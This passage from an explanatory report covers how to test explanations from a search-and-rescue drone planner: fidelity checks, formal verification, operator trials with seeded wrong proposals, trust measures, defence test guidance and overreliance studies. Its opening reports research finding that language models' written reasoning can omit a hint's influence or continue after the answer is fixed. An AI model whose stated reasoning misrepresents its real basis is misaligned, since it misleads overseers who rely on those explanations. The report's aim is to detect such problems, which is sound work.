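The results vary with the task and the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and evidence that a model can keep writing long after its answer is fixed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes work in which answers depended more on the written reasoning for harder problems and for models trained to reason, while larger models without that training often bypassed it. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses an experiment in which reasoning models also did better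 than others, but the experiment used only one kind of hint, a user's stated opinion, on one multiple-choice benchmark.

A drone team shouldn't apply the 20 per cent figure to its own system, because the experiments used different tasks and, in many cases, older models. But it can run the same test, for example by adding "I think the hiker is on the ridge" to the supervisor's message and checking whether the recommended route changes without the explanation mentioning her opinion. The test should include easy decisions, because a model needs its written reasoning least for those.

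### What formal verification can prove

Trials show how a system behaves only in the cases tested. *Formal verification* instead uses mathematics to prove that the system meets a precise specification. The most popular method is *model checking*, in which software compares the specification with every possible execution of the system, as Fisher, Collins and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018).

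For agents built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, a model checker can check the program that will actually run. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of proving that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. The proof covers only the agent's belief, so a drone with a faulty position sensor could satisfy the proven property without being at its destination.

A team could prove similar properties of the software that produces explanations. For instance, it could prove that every belief in an answer was in the decision record at the time, and that the software never explains an action missing from the record. These proofs should be fairly manageable for the drone team's fixed templates.

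For some learned classifiers, software can also prove that the cited reasons were enough to determine the result. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) defines an *abductive explanation* as a set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features' values, and from which no feature can be dropped. For example, a simple classifier might label a shape "person" if it is between 30 and 38 degrees and less than 2 metres long. For a moving shape at 34 degrees and 1.7 metres, the temperature and length form an abductive explanation, and the movement is irrelevant. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) contrasts these explanations, which reflect the function the model computes, with methods that treat the model as a closed box. The proof shows only why the classifier output "person", not that the label is correct, since a sun-warmed rock could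 have the same temperature and length.

Another kind of proof concerns whether the system gives a person enough information to work out a cause. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, write one such requirement as:

□(*ψ* → ∃*X*. K*ₐ*(*X* causes *ψ*))

It means that whenever an event *ψ* happens, there is some cause *X* such that person *a* can know that *X* caused it. "Can know" means that *X* is the cause in every possible history that fits what the person has seen. In this version, *X* covers only the person's own actions.

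One example is an auction in which the price falls until someone bids. A losing bidder who sees only her own bids can't tell how much earlier she should have bid, so the system fails the requirement. If everyone's bids are public, it passes, but the bidders lose their privacy. A third version satisfies both requirements by announcing the time of the first bid but not the bidder's name. The drone team could use the same idea to check a display. If the display shows the same "returning" symbol for high wind and low battery, the supervisor can't tell which one caused Drone 3 to return.

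*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) shows for a related logic that software can always decide whether a finite model meets such a requirement, but the calculation can become very large in practice. The auction prototype handled models with up to several thousand states. In the version with hidden bids, it took roughly ten times as long with five bidders as with two. If each drone had 100 positions and 10 battery levels, four drones would have a trillion combined states, so the team would have to verify a much simpler model, or one drone at a time.

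Fisher and colleagues argue that no finite model can accurately represent the real world, so any simplified model is likely to be wrong somewhere and need refinement. They suggest adding simulation-based tests and monitoring the system while it runs. The drone team could prove that its explanations match the decision record, then use flight trials to check whether the recorded wind matched the actual wind.

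The auction proof also assumes that the observer remembers everything she has seen and draws every conclusion that follows from it. A supervisor monitoring four drones by radio may have missed the only message that explained why Drone 3 turned back.

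## Testing whether operators decide better

An explanation can pass every fidelity test without improving the supervisor's decisions. To find out whether it helps, the team has to watch people make decisions with it and without it. The trial described here tests the planner's explanations of its route proposals, such as "No search of the ravine on record. Ridge 70 per cent covered." The team should run it after the fidelity tests, because there is little point in measuring how well people use false explanations.

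### Setting up the trial

The participants should resemble the people who will run real searches. If part-time volunteers will staff the ground station on winter nights, the trial should recruit people like them. An engineer who wrote the planner knows that its record leaves out ground teams, so they will catch mistakes that a supervisor would miss. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers to assess training on representative users, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews".

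The tester randomly assigns these people to either a group that sees the explanations or a control group that doesn't. Both groups get the same training, planner and proposals. Without a control group, the tester could only compare supervisors' decisions before and after they got the explanations, and any improvement might come from practice.

If the budget allows, a third group is worth adding that sees text of the same length but with no useful content, such as "The planner has compared all available routes." *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an article for people who test defence systems, cites research suggesting that the appearance of transparency can reassure users whether or not the transparency is real. If acceptance rises as much in the third group as in the group with real explanations, the content of the explanations probably isn't the cause.

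Trained supervisors are scarce, so a team may prefer to have each of them work for one session with the explanations and one without. Comparing each person with herself cancels out differences in skill. But a supervisor who has the explanations first may learn that the planner never knows about ground teams, and will still know it in the second session. Separate groups are safer for this feature. (If a pilot study shows that people learn the lesson in an hour and keep it, the team should consider teaching it in the course and dropping the explanation.)

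The supervisor's workload in the trial should be realistic, with four drones in the air, radio calls from ground teams, thermal sightings to judge and a time limit on each proposal. With nothing else to do, she could read every explanation, which would make the explanations look more useful than they are. The control group would also have time to work out the planner's mistakes unaided, which would make the explanations look less useful. These two effects won't reliably cancel out. The Department of Defense wants testers to measure both normal and abnormal workload, within safe limits, and to check whether information is still understandable during realistic peaks.

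The trial also needs wrong proposals, or it can't measure overreliance. The Patriot missile system is an example of what can happen when testing covers too few of the cases where an operator should refuse. According to Razin and Alexander, its testing before the 2003 Iraq war included a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had not included. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system. Razin and Alexander stress that many other factors contributed.

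To seed an error, the tester should create the conditions that cause the software to make it. She can leave the ground team's walk out of the planner's record, as happens in real searches, and have the supervisor hear about it over the radio. The planner then proposes the ravine by itself, and the explanation software generates its own explanation, so the test measures the software's output rather than something the tester wrote.

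Somebody also has to decide which proposals are wrong. A panel of experienced supervisors can do this before the trial, using everything known at the time but without being told where the hiker was later found. A sensible proposal to search the ravine isn't wrong just because the hiker was on the ridge. Proposals the panel disagrees about can stay in the trial for realism, but the tester should leave them out of the main score.

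Finally, the team writes down the main measure, the pass rule and the method of analysis before anyone takes part. Suppose it tests a useless feature on six measures, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one shows a spurious effect is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, and a team that chose its main measure afterwards could report that effect as its main result.

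### How many supervisors and how many errors

A trial can collect 100 decisions about wrong proposals from 100 supervisors who each see one, or from ten supervisors who each see ten. The second design gives less information, because a trusting supervisor tends to accept most of her ten and a sceptical one tends to refuse most of hers.

Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of decisions needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of wrong proposals each person sees, and *ρ* is how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). The table shows how many supervisors each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. It assumes that *ρ* is 0.2 and that supervisors without the explanations accept half of the wrong proposals.

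| Wrong proposals per supervisor | Group size if explanations cut acceptance of wrong proposals from 50% to 25% | Group size if they cut it from 50% to 37.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 244 |
| 2 | 33 | 146 |
| 5 | 20 | 88 |
| 10 | 16 | 69 |
| 20 | 14 | 59 |

Showing each participant ten wrong proposals instead of one greatly reduces the number of participants needed, but increasing it to twenty reduces that number only a little more. Ten is also about as many as will fit in a session. If one proposal in five is wrong, a participant must see 50 proposals to encounter ten wrong ones, which takes 100 minutes at two minutes each. Twenty would take more than three hours, and the later results would partly reflect fatigue.

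The planner's real error rate is one in ten, but this trial doubles it to one in five to keep the session short. Seeing more bad proposals may make supervisors warier than they would be in a real search. Raising the rate to one in two would shorten the session by another hour, but supervisors would soon stop trusting the planner at all.

The formula is only approximate for groups this small, and *ρ* has to be estimated from a pilot study. A statistician can then simulate the trial to see how often it would lead to the correct conclusion.

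### What each measure misses

The tester can measure several steps on the way from an answer to a decision.

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | What does the planner's record show for the ravine? | Whether she uses what she has understood |
| Predicting the system's next act | What will Drone 2 do if the wind passes 12 metres per second? | Whether she can tell a good act from a bad one |
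| Accepting right and wrong proposals | She accepts 36 of 40 right ones and 5 of 10 wrong ones. | Why she decided as she did, and what she neglected meanwhile |
| Situation awareness | Where is each drone, and which has the least charge? | Whether she acts on what she knows |
| Workload | How hard was the last half hour? | Whether an easy session means good support or less checking |
| Trust questionnaire | How far do you agree that the system is reliable? | Whether the trust is deserved, and whether she acts on it |

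The main measure should be how often supervisors accept right and wrong proposals, because it directly measures their decisions. It leaves out what a supervisor does after refusing a proposal, so the tester should also have the panel judge her alternative. The log should record how long she took to decide and whether she opened the explanation. If acceptance of wrong proposals falls by half among people who never opened the explanation, something else caused the drop.

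Testers should ask prediction questions just before the drone's behaviour changes. A drone on a long search leg nearly always continues along it, so a supervisor who always answers "the same as now" will score well without understanding the drone's behaviour.

Testers usually measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking factual questions. The Department of Defense wants measures that go beyond people's own reports. A supervisor who hasn't noticed that Drone 3 turned back will still report that she knows where everything is. The department also advises testers not to commit to these measures unless they will get the resources for them. Freezing the simulation interrupts the work, so the team may want separate sessions for it.

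Workload ratings have a similar weakness, since people may find a session easy because they have stopped checking the planner. A second task helps to distinguish easier work from less checking. The tester can place a warm shape in Drone 4's camera feed and time how long the supervisor takes to notice it. If the explanations improve her route decisions but she takes a minute longer to spot a possible hiker, the team has to weigh the better decisions against the delay.

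These secondary measures are most useful for diagnosing why explanations don't change how often supervisors accept wrong proposals. If comprehension scores are low, the wording may need work. If they are high, the supervisors understood that the planner had no record of a search and accepted the ravine proposal anyway, perhaps because they doubted their own memory of the radio call. A shared map might fix that problem, but better wording won't.

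### Trust questionnaires

Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Two come up often in defence testing. Jian, Bisantz, Drury and Llinas published a scale in 2000 on which people rate how far they agree with 12 statements, such as that they are confident in the system or suspicious of it. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine statements. Some are about whether the person understands the system and its limits, and others are about how well it performs.

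Both take little effort to administer, and their results are easy to compare because other teams use them. But neither tests whether a supervisor's beliefs about the system are correct. She can agree strongly that she understands the planner's limits and still be wrong about them. Her score is also usually a single figure for the whole system, so it can't show whether she trusts the battery forecasts and doubts the search record, which is the pattern the team wants.

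The questionnaires are more informative if supervisors fill them in separately for each operating condition. The Department of Defense wants testers to measure trust across conditions and compare it with how well the system performs in each. Lower ratings for gusting wind than for still air would be a good sign, even though they bring down the average.

A US military programme has tried to develop a measure of trust better suited to soldiers. In 2023 the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to find ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people and autonomous systems interact. An Army laboratory measured trust in AI-enabled weapons, collecting data from 114 soldiers at six kinds of event, from a table-top war game to live firing (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Trust in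 AI and Autonomous Systems*).

They wrote new questions because the general scales had been validated mainly on civilians and on young military personnel with little operational experience. The new questions asked soldiers to compare the machine with a human "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a *factor analysis*, a method for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Three of the four groups made sense: how well the device works and follows the plan, how dangerous or negligent it seems, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. They concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly, and that this may be partly because some questions were confusing, including some that combined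 two questions in one.

The live events also had practical problems. In one, the researchers assigned 18 soldiers to three groups whose drones had different levels of success, a good way to test whether trust follows performance, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The programme's data were still being analysed when Mezzacappa and colleagues published, and their paper describes methods rather than effects on decisions.

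A team building search drones has less money than the US Army, so it should probably not write its own trust scale. It can use TOAST or the scale by Jian and colleagues as a secondary measure and put the effort it saves into designing good errors to seed in its tests.

### The drone trial worked through

Suppose the team tests two versions of the explanation against a control group that sees none. The persuasive version has a fluent paragraph on why the ravine is a promising place to look, and a countdown to when the chance will be lost. The informative version gives only the state of the search record for the two areas.

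Each supervisor judges 50 proposals, 40 right and 10 wrong. All the wrong ones result from gaps in the planner's record, so a good explanation could expose any of them. The tester should add a separate set of proposals based on bad wind forecasts, which the explanation can't expose, to see whether the explanation makes supervisors accept more of them. The results are invented.

| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
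|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| All proposals accepted | 82% | 94.4% | 78.6% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 82.4% | 88.6% |

The lower two rows can be calculated from the upper two. Suppose supervisors accept a share *a* of the right proposals and a share *b* of the wrong ones. They then accept 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* of all proposals and decide correctly in 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *b*) of cases. For the informative version, acceptance is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.786, and correct decisions are 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.886.

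The persuasive version raises acceptance by more than 12 percentage points over no explanation. It barely changes the share of correct decisions, because supervisors accept more right proposals but also more wrong ones, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The informative version lowers acceptance and raises correct decisions by 6.6 points. If the supervisors also filled in a trust questionnaire, and their scores moved in the same direction as their acceptance, a team that required higher trust would approve the persuasive version and reject the informative one, even though supervisors accept eight in ten wrong proposals with the persuasive version and two or three in ten with the informative one.

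So higher trust can't be a pass criterion, though Razin and Alexander point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximising it. Lower trust is also unsuitable. If an alarming display made supervisors accept only 60 per cent of right proposals and 10 per cent of wrong ones, it would cut overreliance even further than the informative version does, but supervisors would decide correctly only 66 per cent of the time.

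The share of correct decisions is a better criterion, but it depends on how many proposals are wrong, which was one in five in the trial. At the planner's real rate of one in ten, if supervisors behaved the same way, they would make 90.2 per cent of decisions correctly with the persuasive version and 90.3 per cent with the informative version. With one wrong proposal in twenty, the persuasive version would be ahead, by 94 per cent to 91. As the planner becomes more accurate, this measure increasingly favours features that persuade supervisors to accept its proposals.

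That would be reasonable if both kinds of mistake did equal harm, but in a search they may not. Suppose accepting a wrong proposal does five times as much harm as refusing a right one. At the planner's real error rate, 100 proposals without an explanation lead to 5 wrong acceptances and 9 wrong refusals, for a total harm of 5 × 5 + 9 = 34. The total is 5 × 8 + 1.8 = 41.8 with the persuasive version, which is worse than having no explanation, and 5 × 2.5 + 7.2 = 19.7 with the informative one. People will argue about the factor of five, so they should settle it before the trial.

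The pass rule should therefore use the top two rows of the table separately, as the team's requirement for the what-if query does. The informative version would easily meet that requirement, because it halves wrong acceptances, when a cut of a quarter is enough, and slightly reduces wrong refusals. The persuasive version fails because it does not achieve the required cut in wrong acceptances.

With 16 supervisors in each group, the measured reduction of 25 points in wrong acceptances has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The true reduction could therefore be as small as 8 points, which is less than the required quarter (12.5 points). The trial would give good evidence that the explanation helps, but not that it helps as much as the contract requires. Establishing that would take around 50 supervisors in each group. The contract has to specify whether the measured reduction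 must reach a quarter or whether the trial must rule out a smaller true reduction, because the second kind of trial costs about three times as much.

### What US defence guidance asks for

Three US Department of Defense documents deal with tests of this kind. They are written for military systems, but a civilian team can borrow from them.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, has the most authority because the department's own test organisations must follow its procedures. They must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret an autonomous system's actions, including when it leaves its expected operating conditions. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating how people and the machine work as a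 team.

The manual has testers withhold an independent set of test data from the developers, much as the contract for the what-if query keeps the trial's proposals secret. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it has no procedure for testing explanations written by a language model.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems draws on a framework from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The framework lists 13 things to test, including users' workload, training and knowledge of the system's limits. For explanations, the department tells testers to state which definition of explainable AI they are using and to measure the effect on mission performance and users' decisions. This is the right thing to measure, and the drone trial does something close to it. But according to the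 guidebook, no ready-made measure exists, so each programme has to build its own.

The third document, the September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, prescribes different tests for different levels of human involvement. When the operator is in the loop, the Department of Defense wants testers to focus on whether the interface communicates the system's recommendations effectively and lets people make informed decisions. The trial of route proposals is a test of this kind.

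When the operator is on the loop, testers should assess whether the system detects anomalies and alerts her, and whether she responds effectively. Suppose Drone 2 is searching the ravine on a route the supervisor has already accepted, and the tester freezes its thermal camera on one image. The drone flies on, and in a 15-minute search, the map marks about another 7 per cent of the ravine as searched each minute, though nobody has looked at it. The tester records whether an alert appears, how long the supervisor takes to act on it, and whether she sends the drone back to where the image froze. The tester should also record interventions when nothing is wrong, because a display that makes supervisors recall healthy drones wastes search time.

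Some of these faults should produce no alert, since the software won't detect every failure in real use. The supervisor's only clue might then be that the picture hasn't changed. If every fault in the trial triggered an alert, the trial would measure how well she responds to alerts but not how well she monitors the system without them.

On-the-loop trials need more people because each session can include fewer faults. Ten wrong proposals in 100 minutes are tolerable, but ten frozen cameras would lead anyone to expect faults. With one fault per session, detecting a fall in missed faults from 50 to 25 per cent takes 55 supervisors in each group, the largest sample in the earlier table.

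When the operator is out of the loop, there are no operator decisions to compare between groups during the action, so the tests check whether the system acts reliably and within its orders.

The Department of Defense wants more than questionnaires about users' opinions, but it describes its own models and measures for human-autonomy teams as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Current metrics rely on single-use test cases that don't show how well people and machines perform as partners, and traditional metrics such as reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters. The methods also depend on people responding predictably and similarly across settings, which they may not do under stress.

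That last assumption is also a problem for the drone trial. A supervisor in a simulator knows that nobody is in danger, so she may read explanations more calmly than she would at two in the morning with the missing hiker's family in the next room. The team can't insert wrong proposals into a live search to see who accepts them, but it can make the simulation harder and replay decisions from real searches with the supervisors who made them.

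## What experiments with operators have found

A trial can measure overreliance only if the system is sometimes wrong. Two of the trials closest to the drone search included no deliberate errors, but a third, on managing several unmanned vehicles at once, included some.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff tested explanations from goal-plan trees on adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. They were randomly assigned to get full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. After each scenario, they rated their trust and said whether they believed the system had done what it should. They also filled in a longer trust questionnaire for each system. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios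 and chose between them.

Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, or about 35 per group. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check and another 27 whose answers to the short and long trust questions differed by at least 2 points out of 10. Those 27 were about one in five of the people who passed the attention checks, which is a reason for caution about relying on trust questionnaires.

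Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both the pancake robot (*p* = 0.009) and the drone (*p* = 0.042). On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians with full explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper's two passages are inconsistent about which median belongs to which system.

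The other benefits of contrastive explanations were less consistent. Participants who got them were more confident that the system had acted correctly in two of the six scenarios, and felt they understood it better in one. With six scenarios tested, a single significant result could easily be a false positive.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust among people who saw no explanation was 3.33 for one system and 3.5 for the other, slightly higher than among people who saw full explanations. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were significantly less convinced that the system had acted correctly than people with none. However, with groups of 35, the trial had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

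Full explanations lowered confidence in two scenarios, the robot flipping a pancake with a spatula and the drone heading for a charging station. These were also the only two in which participants preferred the full explanation when they saw both versions side by side. A drone team that asked supervisors which version they liked could therefore choose the one that makes supervisors doubt a correct decision.

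Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust. For the drone, part of the difference in trust between the full and contrastive explanations may come from one confusing statement. In two of its three scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation in the paper's supplement cites a task to guide the first responder. The contrastive explanation leaves that line out.

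People who trusted technology more in general also tended to put more trust in the pancake robot (*ρ* = 0.52) and the drone (*ρ* = 0.38). A team that compares two small groups of supervisors could easily mistake a difference in general trust for an effect of the explanations.

None of the six scenarios contained a seeded error, so more trust was a reasonable response. But the trial can't show whether a contrastive explanation would also have raised trust in a drone that left a responder stranded while its battery was full. A study cited by Winikoff comes closer to this question: Omeiza and colleagues (2021) found that contrastive explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour did not significantly improve understanding compared with plain "why" explanations. The contrastive explanations did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss, which helps an investigator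 afterwards but not an operator who has to prevent the collision.

### Explanations of a self-driving car

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA, their method for explaining the behaviour of a simulated self-driving car, in two surveys on Prolific. In the first, 54 people in the United States watched short animated videos of the car and explained its behaviour in their own words. The researchers selected 25 high-quality explanations for each of four scenarios. In the second survey, 200 people each watched two scenarios and, for each, rated ten explanations on a five-point scale, drawn from a pool of 25 written by people and five generated by CEMA. Half the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that the car had generated them.

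CEMA's explanations scored 3.31 on average, 0.16 higher than the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When nothing distinguished CEMA's explanations from the human ones, people rated CEMA's significantly higher. So the software's explanations were at least as convincing as good explanations from non-experts. But the participants had no access to the car's actual reasons, so a plausible false explanation might have scored just as well, and ratings like these can't replace the fidelity tests.

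To measure trust, the researchers asked half of the participants nine questions before showing them any explanations, and asked the other half the same questions afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, on a five-point scale. For example, average agreement with a statement about feeling safe relying on a self-driving car was 2.43 in the first group and 2.58 in the second, both below the midpoint of 3.

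Even this small rise is less certain than its significance level (*p* < 0.05) suggests. The main analysis accounts for differences between the nine questions, but not for each person having answered all nine. Under the formula for repeated decisions by the same supervisor, a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.4 between one person's answers would roughly double the standard error from 0.05 to 0.10, and a rise of 0.11 could then easily be due to chance. Gyevnar and colleagues report that models with more variables did not significantly change the results, although those models often failed to converge.

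The rise also can't be credited to CEMA alone, because the second group had read human explanations too. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly reported more trust, but they may have viewed self-driving cars more favourably from the start.

The car behaved rationally in all four scenarios, and nobody had to decide whether to let it continue. Several participants said they would have preferred more cautious driving. Gyevnar and colleagues reason that an explanation of an efficient but riskier manoeuvre has to overcome this wariness. A safety engineer might see the wariness as good judgement, and would want to know whether the explanation had informed the passengers or only persuaded them.

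Explanations may also need more detail to affect trust. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2022), who found that explaining a car's behaviour only by high-level causes, such as a lane change or a turn, had little effect on drivers' trust.

### An assistant that was wrong three times in eight

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment much more like the drone search. Participants acted as an operator directing several different unmanned vehicles through a computer. For each mission, a software assistant recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the assistant, which differed in how much they showed of its reasoning and uncertainty.

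Outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes, made the assistant wrong in three of every eight missions. The drone planner made the same kind of mistake about the ravine. Anyone who always accepted the assistant's first choice would have been right in only 62.5 per cent of missions, so the experiment penalised blind acceptance.

As transparency increased, operators performed better, trusted the assistant more and found it easier to use. Their workload and response times did not increase. This is the best evidence among these studies that showing a system's reasoning can help people who have information the system lacks.

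The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because the assistant was wrong equally often at all three levels of transparency. Operators may have trusted it more because they could now tell when to use it, which would be sensible, or because the fuller display looked more professional. The better performance supports the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second.

The drone team may also not see an improvement of the same size. Its planner is wrong once in ten proposals, and a supervisor who rarely sees a mistake has less reason to look for one. Each participant in the experiment used all three versions, so what they learned with one could carry over to the next.

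Other experiments on transparency gave less consistent results. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, compared five studies, including the one by Mercado and colleagues. Operators generally performed better when they could see the agent's reasoning, but in experiments by Wright and colleagues, adding still more information made performance worse. Response times and workload did not seem to change with transparency.

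The studies disagreed most about whether to show the system's uncertainty:

| Measure | Result in favour of showing uncertainty | Result against, or no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | In Mercado and colleagues' study, trust rose only when operators saw uncertainty. | In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, reasoning raised trust but uncertainty added nothing. |
| Ease of use | Mercado and colleagues found higher ratings with reasoning and uncertainty. | Stowers and colleagues found lower ratings when they added uncertainty. |
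| Situation awareness | None | Selkowitz and colleagues found an improvement with reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when they included uncertainty as well. |

Only Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness, so the last row depends on a single study. Bhaskara concludes that the findings don't establish how much information operators should get, or what kind. Because the findings disagree, the drone team has reason to test the "about 80 per cent" in its confidence report separately from the explanation. If the team tested both together and performance didn't change, a helpful explanation might have offset the effect of a confusing percentage.

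### Do explanations make people accept too much?

The best-known argument about explanations and overreliance began outside robotics. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people help from an AI system about as accurate as they were on three sets of problems, including judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase the gain, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The invented persuasive explanation in the drone trial has the same effect.

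Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) challenged the idea that this is unavoidable. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money a participant could earn. When an explanation made it much easier to check the AI's answer than to solve the maze unaided, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

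The two results are compatible. A person can check a highlighted route through a maze by following it with a finger, but highlighted words in a review, or an argument for one answer to a law-school question, still leave the reader to work through the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations in some earlier experiments failed to reduce overreliance partly because they didn't make checking easy enough.

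Some of the drone planner's explanations are easier to check than others. If the supervisor remembers the ground team's radio call, she can check "No search of the ravine on record" in a moment. To check "The ravine is the most promising area", she would have to compare the terrain, the wind, four batteries and the search record herself. The cost-benefit account predicts that the first explanation will help her reject wrong proposals and that the second will mostly reassure her.

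It also predicts that the first explanation will work less well when she is busy, because a few seconds for checking are then harder to spare. Higher stakes might have the opposite effect. If people check more when a right answer earns them more, a supervisor may be more careful in a real search than in a simulator.

Mercado and colleagues' experiment fits this account, because their operators had the outside information needed to catch the assistant's mistakes. But the researchers didn't test the account, since they didn't vary how hard the assistant's reasoning was to check.

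More recent studies are only indirectly relevant to the argument. In *Show Me How* (2025), 34 people used a chatbot to find out what they could change to get a different decision from an AI system. People who already knew something about the subject asked more follow-up questions than novices, which the researchers took as a sign that novices may rely on the chatbot too much. But asking few questions is weak evidence of overreliance, because a novice may stop asking when the answer is clear or when she doesn't know what else to ask.

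In Winikoff's 2026 trial, full explanations lowered participants' confidence in two scenarios, which is evidence against a general rule that explanations make people more accepting. Winikoff also cites a 2019 study by Kaptein and colleagues, in which explanations made users of a health-support program for children with type 1 diabetes less likely to follow its recommendations. Kaptein and colleagues speculated that the explanations might have put users off by telling them things they already knew.

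So a team can't assume that an explanation will push supervisors in one particular direction.

### Volunteers and trained operators

Most of the people in these trials were not operators. The table compares the trials that bear most directly on trust and reliance.

| Study | Participants | Was the system ever wrong? | Did they decide whether to follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | 104 online volunteers | No seeded errors | No |
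| Gyevnar and colleagues, second survey | 200 online volunteers | No seeded errors | No |
| Mercado and colleagues | People playing the role of an operator | Yes, in 3 of 8 missions | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues | Online workers | Yes | Yes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 731 online volunteers | Yes | Yes |

The studies of trained people described earlier mostly concern something other than explanations of particular predictions. The pilots in Lee and See's review knew about an aid's limits beforehand, Mezzacappa and colleagues' soldiers helped to develop a measure of trust, and the physicians in Tate's example used detection aids.

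Results from volunteers could underestimate or overestimate how much explanations help trained supervisors. A trained supervisor knows things that a volunteer doesn't, such as how long a drone takes to change its battery, so she can get more out of a short explanation. The difference between informed users and novices in *Show Me How* suggests that knowledge changes how people use such features. But a supervisor may be more confident in her own judgement, and so ignore an explanation that would have persuaded a volunteer.

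The volunteers also had an easier job than a supervisor does. They read about a rescue drone at home, where they had no other drones to watch and could spend a minute on each sentence. If full explanations put off readers with that much time, they are unlikely to suit a supervisor with 20 seconds. But an explanation that volunteers find clear may still take too long to read during a live search.

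Online trials are still useful for cheap early comparisons. A drone team could show 100 volunteers two wordings of an explanation and drop the one more of them misread. It should then test the remaining wording on trained supervisors before claiming that the explanation improves decisions.

### Trials of what-if queries

There is much less evidence for what-if queries than for explanations. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared the two early on in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*. They showed more than 200 people examples of how a sensor-driven system behaved, gave them different kinds of explanation, and tested how well they understood the system. What-if was one of those kinds, but the improvement named in the title came from explaining why the system did or didn't do something.

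That result is weak evidence about the drone supervisor's query. The participants were trying to learn a fixed rule, and someone who has been told the rule doesn't need a tool for trying out examples of it. The answer to the supervisor's query changes during the search, so she can't learn it once and for all. The trial by Lim and colleagues also doesn't show whether a what-if answer helps someone refuse a bad proposal, because it measured understanding.

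*Show Me How* tested a more interactive tool for asking what-if questions. Of the 34 participants, 30 completed the what-if task, taking about two minutes on average. This shows that most people can use such a tool without much trouble when they have time. During a search, though, two minutes would take up two-fifths of the time the supervisor has to decide about the ravine. The participants were also asking about an automated decision that affected a person, and no vehicle was moving while they typed.

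In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people recruited through personal contacts said which of two kinds of explanation they preferred for a smart environment's behavior in six scenes. One kind gave the cause of an event. The other, called *counterfactual*, described what would have had to be different for something else to happen. A counterfactual explanation resembles a what-if answer, but the software picks the question, and a supervisor who wants to know about her own alternative needs to pick it herself. The participants' preferences also don't show that either kind leads to better decisions, especially since Winikoff's participants preferred full explanations in the same scenarios where those explanations lowered justified confidence.

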